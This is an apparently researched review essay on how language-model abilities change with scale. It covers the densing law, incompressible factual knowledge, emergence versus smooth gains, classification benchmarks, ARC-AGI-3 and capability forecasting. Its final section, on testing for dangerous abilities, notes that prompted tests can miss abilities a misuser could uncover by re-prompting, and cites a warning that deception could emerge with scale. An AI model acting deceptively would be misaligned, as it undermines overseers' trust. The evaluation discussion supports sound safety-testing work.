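Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured how quickly the size needed for a given score has fallen. They define a model's density as

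density = effective size / actual size,

where the effective size is the number of parameters that a model from a fixed reference family would need to match its score. A 2-billion-parameter model that does as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

Working out the effective size takes two steps because small reference models score at chance on most of the tests. Xiao and colleagues trained reference models with 5 to 800 million parameters and fitted a curve that predicts their loss on correct answers from their size and amount of training text. They then used larger public models to fit an S-shaped curve that predicts test score from loss. To find a model's effective size, they used the second curve to convert its score to a loss and the first to convert that loss to a size, assuming 1 trillion tokens of training text.

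Across 29 open pretrained models released since 2023 and five benchmarks, including MMLU, the highest density so far followed

ln(density) = 0.007 · t + constant,

with t in days. Density therefore doubles, and the size needed for a given score halves, about every 3.3 months, or roughly twelvefold a year. MiniCPM-2.4B, for example, matched Mistral-7B four months after its release with about a third of the parameters. Xiao and colleagues note that the rate depends on the benchmarks and the reference models.

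The MMLU scores above allow a rough check over a longer period. ModernBERT-Large-Instruct nearly matched GPT-3's 43.9% about 57 months after GPT-3 appeared, with 1/443 of the parameters. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for roughly this score halved 8.8 times, or once every six and a half months. One pair of models is weak evidence, and an equally good small model may have appeared earlier, which would mean a faster rate. Xiao and colleagues also found that density grew about 50% faster after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

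Several developments contributed, and some of them cannot be repeated. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, lists the main ones:

- Developers learned from newer scaling laws that earlier models had too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on.
- As the cost of running models grew, it became worthwhile to train smaller ones for longer than those laws recommend.
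- Developers used large models to train small ones (distillation).
- They also generated new training text with models.

The change in scaling laws was a one-time correction, so Erdil did not expect the largest models to keep shrinking and forecast that the next generation would probably be larger than GPT-4.

Longer training lowers the parameter threshold but not necessarily the compute threshold. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters nearly matches Llama 2 with 70 billion, but the two took similar amounts of compute to train. This is a large gain in density by Xiao and colleagues' measure, because it compares each model with a reference trained on a fixed amount of text. Preparation for the test also raises measured density. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how much the best accuracy for a given amount of compute had improved since November 2023. After they gave every model the same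 fine-tuning, the improvement shrank to about a sixth of its original size on MMLU and a fifth on GSM8K. Models can therefore reach a given score at a smaller size largely because they are trained longer and better prepared for the test, rather than because they learn more per operation.

The evidence on distillation is mixed. BERT Mini matched a model 30 times its size on one sentiment task by learning from the larger model's predictions. Xiao and colleagues found that general-purpose models made by distillation or pruning (removing parts of a network) usually have a lower density than the originals. But a distilled model with a lower density than its teacher can still be better than other models of its size, which is often what a user wants.

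Knowledge of obscure facts does not follow the trend. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity, about facts such as the founding year of a little-known museum or the field of a rarely cited researcher. A model can't work out such answers, so it has to store them. Even if the founding year is known to fall within the last 500 years or so, storing it takes about 9 bits, and earlier research estimated that a model can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

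Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of size (R² = 0.91). Release date made little difference. Among 100 dated models, accuracy at a fixed size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Li calculated that a trend like the one Xiao and colleagues found would have produced a rise of 1.29 points a month.

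Li concludes that factual knowledge does not compress, which somewhat overstates the result. The data are compatible with a gain of up to 4 points a year and mostly concern rare facts. Exam knowledge is more common in training text, and a small model can learn more of it through longer training, as Llama 3 apparently did. How far a threshold can still fall therefore depends on what the classifier has to know. Sorting little-known researchers by field takes thousands of rare facts, far more than sorting reviews into good and bad, which takes few.

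## Jumps or small gains from further scaling

Some researchers expect further scaling to give models abilities that nobody predicted, while others expect mostly small improvements in what models can already do.

### Two expectations

Wei and colleagues expect further scaling to produce more unexpected abilities. In 2022, the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models still did no better than chance on dozens of BIG-Bench tasks, many of which involved abstract reasoning such as chess or hard mathematics. They call such tasks "prime candidates for future emergence". One of their reasons is that PaLM did better than chance on WiC, the word-sense task, after GPT-3 had failed. Another is that developers don't deliberately build few-shot tasks into pretraining, so nobody knows the full range of tasks a model can do. They acknowledge that scaling may not always work, because some tasks may be too unlike anything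 in the training text and some abilities may stop improving before they are useful.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022) similarly argues that the predictable fall in loss with scale encourages companies to build larger models, but that the consequences of releasing a model are hard to foresee because its specific abilities are unpredictable.

In the draft post *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), the forum author nostalgebraist argues that scaling mostly "de-noises" abilities that small models already show, making them more reliable and easier to access but adding no fundamentally new ones. Nostalgebraist accepts that loss will keep falling as models grow, and that a model which had learned every pattern in its training text would have a large share of human abilities. The disagreement is over how much each realistic increase in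 size adds. Nostalgebraist expects future models to be highly useful but still weak at abstract reasoning.

Part of nostalgebraist's argument is that prompting underestimates what a model of any size can do and exaggerates how much ability grows with size. A language model learns to continue a text as its writer would, mistakes included, so it won't necessarily give the best answer it could. A prompted score also depends on both whether the model can tell which task the prompt describes and whether it can do that task. Larger models improve at both, but people tend to attribute the whole gain to the second. The main example is that prompted GPT-3 did about as well on most tasks as fine-tuned BERT-large, which is 500 times smaller.

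The other part is about training. Raising the probability of the right token from 1% to 2% lowers the loss on it by 0.69, while raising it from 50% to 51% lowers it by only 0.02. nostalgebraist infers that extra capacity goes first to whatever the model predicts worst. If so, every ability should appear early in a weak form and improve slowly.

The measurement argument has held up well. Small models often did much better after fine-tuning or with a different scoring method, as Falcon-7B did on science questions. The training argument is weaker. Loss is an average over all the training text, so a skill that affects one token in a million barely changes it, even if the model predicts that token very badly. Baherwani and colleagues also found that progress can be abrupt when a model must first learn the right attention pattern.

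nostalgebraist added caveats on publishing the draft, and no longer endorsed every claim in it. GPT-3's arithmetic was already an exception, and early BIG-Bench results included two tasks on which performance rose suddenly at around 100 billion parameters.

In a comment on the post, the researcher janus agreed with much of it but still expected jumps. Many tasks take a long series of steps, and one mistake can ruin the result. On a 100-step task, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds only 0.003% of the time. The success rate rises to 37% at 99% accuracy per step and to 90% at 99.9%. The arithmetic is the same as for exact match, but the jump matters in practice here because a half-finished task may be worthless.

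nostalgebraist replied that writing ordinary text also takes many steps, yet its quality improves smoothly. A slightly odd word rarely spoils a text, and even small models choose acceptable words nearly every time. The success rate per step has to pass through a narrow range for a jump to occur, although nostalgebraist conceded that this must happen at some point for any task with many steps. A classifier that outputs one label takes only one step, so janus's argument gives no reason to expect jumps there.

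### Ordinary classification

Models have little left to gain on familiar classification tests. Valdes Gonzalez fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) on 25,000 to 560,000 texts or more than 47,000 phrases, depending on the dataset, and prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than GPT-4o on every dataset. The table gives each method's best F1 score.

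| Dataset | Classes | Best fine-tuned model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Points left above the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 2 | 94.8 | 96.5 | 3.5 |
| SST-2 (phrases from film reviews) | 2 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 5.6 |
| AG News (topics) | 4 | 94.6 | 91.4 | 5.4 |
| DBPedia (topics) | 14 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 0.6 |

A perfect model would gain at most 5.6 points on any of these datasets, and less if some labels are wrong or debatable. These tests therefore could not show a large jump in ability, even if one had occurred.

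The models differ much more in price than in score. Valdes Gonzalez estimates that classifying a million IMDB film reviews costs $33 with RoBERTa and $1,175 with Claude prompted without examples, which scores 1.6 points higher.

Valdes Gonzalez concludes from DBPedia that moving to large generative models does not improve results on this kind of task. The experiment cannot show that, because only the small models were trained on labelled data. A fair test of size would fine-tune both. Aarab's results show how much small masked models depend on labels. Without any task training, BERT-large, DeBERTa-v3-large and ModernBERT-large averaged F1 scores of 0.20 to 0.22 on eight English datasets. Versions trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another averaged 0.45 to 0.55 on the same datasets.

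The tie on SST-2 may also overstate how well the fine-tuned models perform. The three parts of the data add up to 67,349 examples, the size of the public training set, which contains many overlapping phrases from the same sentences. A random split probably put phrases from the same sentence into both the training and the test data.

On AG News, all three fine-tuned models scored about 94, while adding solved examples to the prompt lowered Claude's score slightly, from 91.4 to 90.6. The fine-tuned models probably scored higher because they learned the dataset's labelling convention from thousands of labelled stories. For example, a story about a software company's profits could count as business or technology, and a larger model might understand the story better but still not pick the label the dataset's makers chose.

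Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2025), in *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages*, found a similar difference between tasks. They compared fine-tuned masked models with nine prompted models on 14 test sets in English and five South Slavic languages. The prompts described the labels but contained no solved examples. On sentiment in parliamentary speeches, most prompted models matched or beat a masked model trained on 13,000 labelled examples. On news topics (17 labels), speech topics (22 labels) and web page genres (8 labels), the fine-tuned models beat most of the prompted ones. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues suggest that sentiment is a broad concept that large models can already recognise, while labelling topics and genres depends on specific guidelines.

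Across all the test sets, GPT-5 had an average rank of 2.29 out of 10, GPT-4o 2.36, the fine-tuned models 3.21 and the older GPT-3.5-Turbo 8.79. Average rank improved greatly from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-4o but hardly changed from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Ranks don't show how far apart the scores are, and some of the test sets are small. The South Slavic genre sets have 80 texts each, so an accuracy of 85% would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

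Models also have less room to improve on these tests than the gap between their scores and a perfect score. The labellers' agreement was close to or above 0.667 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. If careful readers disagree about a label, even a much better model will not always choose the one in the dataset.

Further scaling is more likely to bring small gains than jumps in ordinary classification, partly because models already score near the maximum on the tests. Small gains there are only weak evidence about how scaling will affect tasks on which models still fail.

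### Hard tasks

ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which a model has to work out how small interactive environments behave. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), humans could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, a result that ARC Prize verified (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, November 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the same set-up, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

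nostalgebraist's forecast that language models would stay weak at abstract reasoning was wrong. But the rise is not evidence about parameter count alone. OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose the sizes of these models, and their training methods changed too. Two dates also don't reveal the shape of the curve, because models released in between may have had intermediate scores.

The score also depends on the test's set-up. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70% with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models. The standard score therefore partly measures how well the model handles the set-up, just as multiple-choice scores partly measure how well a model answers by letter. Solving an environment also takes many steps, so a modest improvement at each step could raise the score steeply, as janus expected.

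Mathematics offers a comparison at a fixed size. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, analysed about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026, most of which had further training after pretraining. They estimated the 98th percentile of scores, which is roughly the best that developers achieve in practice. For models with 13 billion parameters, it changed as follows:

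| Test | Start of the period | End of the period |
|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 (the hardest problems in a mathematics collection) | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 15% | 52% |

MATH Level 5 went from almost impossible to nearly solved without any increase in parameter count. The likely causes are more training text, better data and better post-training. Post-training seems especially important, because models with only ordinary pretraining scored far below the attainable level on MATH. On MMLU-Pro, such models already scored close to the attainable level. Larger models also kept their advantage on MMLU-Pro, which fits the finding that obscure facts take up space in a model.

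Some of the gain in mathematics could come from leaked answers. Zhang and colleagues looked for leaks by comparing scores on a 2025 mathematics competition with scores on MATH-500, an older set of problems. Models released after the competition did not do significantly better on it than their MATH-500 scores predicted (p = 0.15). But because this check uses the older problems as its baseline, it would miss leaks that raised scores on MATH.

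Wei and colleagues were therefore right that models would solve hard mathematics, one of the areas they had named. Their expectation that scale would bring new abilities is harder to confirm, because a model gained this ability through better and longer training, without an increase in size.

### How accurate forecasts are

If new abilities arrive gradually, researchers should be able to predict accuracy from smaller models. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, did this with a simple formula. Let Q be the share of the distance from guessing to a perfect score,

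Q = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance),

and let C be the training compute. Then

−ln Q = A / C^α,

where A and α are positive constants for each test.

Suppose a model scores 40% on four-option questions, so that Q = 0.2 and −ln Q = 1.61. If α is 0.2 (an invented value), a model with ten times the compute has −ln Q = 1.02, which gives Q = 0.36 and an accuracy of 52%. A model with a hundredth of the first model's compute would score 26.3%, and a test would need about 8,500 questions to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that score from guessing. A smooth formula can therefore produce a curve that looks flat and then rises.

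Krajewski and colleagues trained 130 models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the formula to results from the smaller training budgets, then used it to predict accuracy at budgets up to 6.7 times the largest one in the fit. For comparison, they also fitted a more flexible formula that allows a bend in the curve. The table gives the mean error in percentage points.

| Test | Simple formula | Formula with a bend |
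|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| WinoGrande | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 1.9 | 5.6 |
| TriviaQA | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| HellaSwag | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| GSM8K | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| Average of all 12 tests | 2.0 | 2.5 |

An average error of 2 points is small enough to be useful for planning, but the models all used the same training recipe and the same ratio of training text to parameters. Krajewski and colleagues also excluded models that scored within 5 points of guessing from the fit, because such scores are noisy. The method can therefore predict how an ability will improve once models score clearly above guessing, but not when it will first appear. The emergence law is meant to predict that point from fine-tuned scores, although its successful forecasts reached only about two to four times more compute.

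Lourie and colleagues are more pessimistic, having found predictable improvement on only 39% of tasks. On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, showed no trend, or was too noisy to classify as predictable. On CommonsenseQA, they found an irregular curve in one study and a clean one in another that used more answer options. BoolQ seemed to have no trend in one study only because the models covered too narrow a range of loss.

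The two results are less contradictory than they look. Krajewski and colleagues chose 12 popular tests, kept their recipe fixed and dropped the scores near chance, all of which makes prediction easier. Lourie and colleagues included many tasks on which small models may simply have been guessing. Their 39% is the share of tasks that fit a particular kind of curve, so it doesn't measure how many points off a forecast would be.

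Zhang and colleagues estimate the scores developers can expect to reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. At 10²⁴ operations, the estimates are 83% on IFEval (following instructions), 56% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on MATH Level 5. They fitted the attainable level to models from one period and checked whether 98% of the next period's models scored below it. On four of six tests, the actual share was within 2 percentage points of 98%.

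That result is weaker than it sounds, because the 2 points refer to the share of models and not to accuracy. A forecast that the attainable score is always 100% would also be off by only 2 points, since every model would fall below it. Zhang and colleagues also used a measure that penalizes forecasts for being too high, and on that measure their curve had about 21% less error than a single score for all levels of compute. They compared later models only within the range of compute that the earlier period already covered, so the comparison doesn't test forecasts for larger models. In mathematics, newer models beat the forecast more often than they would have if it were accurate.

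Loss is easier to predict than accuracy, but forecasts of loss also become unreliable far from the data. *Small-Scale Experiments* fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them at 268 million. No law was visible with 4 or 16 combinations of training settings per size, but with 256 the law predicted the larger models' loss well. But when the team drew separate samples of 128 runs at each size and extended the curves much further, the forecasts varied widely because they depended on each sample's estimate of the lowest possible loss.

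The same experiments show that ordinary size comparisons tend to exaggerate the benefit of size. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of random settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If researchers do the same small amount of tuning at every size, the small models will tend to fall further short of what they could do.

Some researchers look for signs of progress before accuracy rises. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) replaces accuracy with the bits per byte needed to encode the right answer, which fall as the answer becomes more probable. On GSM8K and two other tests, this measure followed pretraining loss closely even where accuracy was near zero. But it can also improve just because a model has learned the answer format.

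Other researchers look for early signs inside the network. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) uses one such sign to predict when induction heads will form in a particular training run. To measure false alarms, the experiments include runs in which the data or architecture prevents the ability from developing. This test is promising, but induction heads are well understood, and nobody knows what to look for with most useful or dangerous abilities.

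Predicting the course of a single run is difficult even after it has started. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language models and other forecasters the first 20% of a training curve. The best forecaster's error was about a third of that from repeating the last value on smooth loss curves, but more than half on the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail. These forecasts were of training curves rather than test accuracy, but they suggest that chance differences between seeds will be hard to predict.

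### Testing for dangerous abilities

Companies and governments test whether models can help with harmful tasks, and may conclude from a low score that a model is safe to release. Wei and colleagues warn that risks such as deception and producing harmful content could emerge in the same way as useful abilities.

A prompted score at chance is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, because the model may fail due to the prompt's wording, the answer format or the scoring rule. In a comment, janus reports that GPT-3 sorted lists of five numbers correctly 28% of the time after a plain description of the task, 50% with ten examples, and 76% when the prompt looked like code. A tester who tried only the plain description would have badly underestimated GPT-3's ability to sort, and someone who wants to misuse a model can keep trying other prompts.

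Fine-tuning is more likely than prompting to reveal an ability the model already has, but it can also teach the model a new one. An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the conclusion. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. If it does, a prompted test misses the ability 60% of the time and a fine-tuned test misses it 10% of the time. If it doesn't, the model always scores at chance on the prompted test, but fine-tuning teaches it the ability 30% of the time.

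| Result | Probability that the model already had the ability |
|---|---|
| Prompted score at chance | 20% |
| Fine-tuned score at chance | 6% |
| Fine-tuned score well above chance | 56% |

The failed prompted test lowers the probability only from 30% to 20%. Failure after fine-tuning is much more reassuring if the training worked, which testers can check by using several seeds and by training the model on a harmless task of similar difficulty. Success after fine-tuning is ambiguous.

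nostalgebraist doubts that the ambiguity matters much, because training only a network's bias terms, a tiny share of its weights, can bring the benefits of full fine-tuning. Such a small change seems more likely to strengthen patterns the model already recognizes than to add new ones. That is plausible for a familiar task with few examples. It is less convincing when the training data contain the knowledge being tested, as when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used 600,000 mathematics examples.

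Testers can reduce the ambiguity by training on few examples and testing on facts not in those examples. They can also give the same training to a weaker model. If the weaker model improves as much, the training data probably taught the ability.

If a model's weights are public, anyone with suitable data can fine-tune it, so an ability that a little training adds is nearly as worrying as one the model already has. If a company only lets users send prompts, the abilities the model has without further training matter more.

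A small test can also miss an ability that a model shows only rarely. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 37% chance of failing all 100 attempts in a test, but a user who makes another 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. A score of zero on a small test therefore leaves considerable risk if a single success could do harm.

Even a sound negative result applies only to the model and set-up that the testers used. The leading models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to over 70% in eight months, and the set-up alone changed GPT-6.2 Astra's score by 30 points. Testers need to repeat their tests when developers train a model further or give it new tools, even if its parameter count stays the same.
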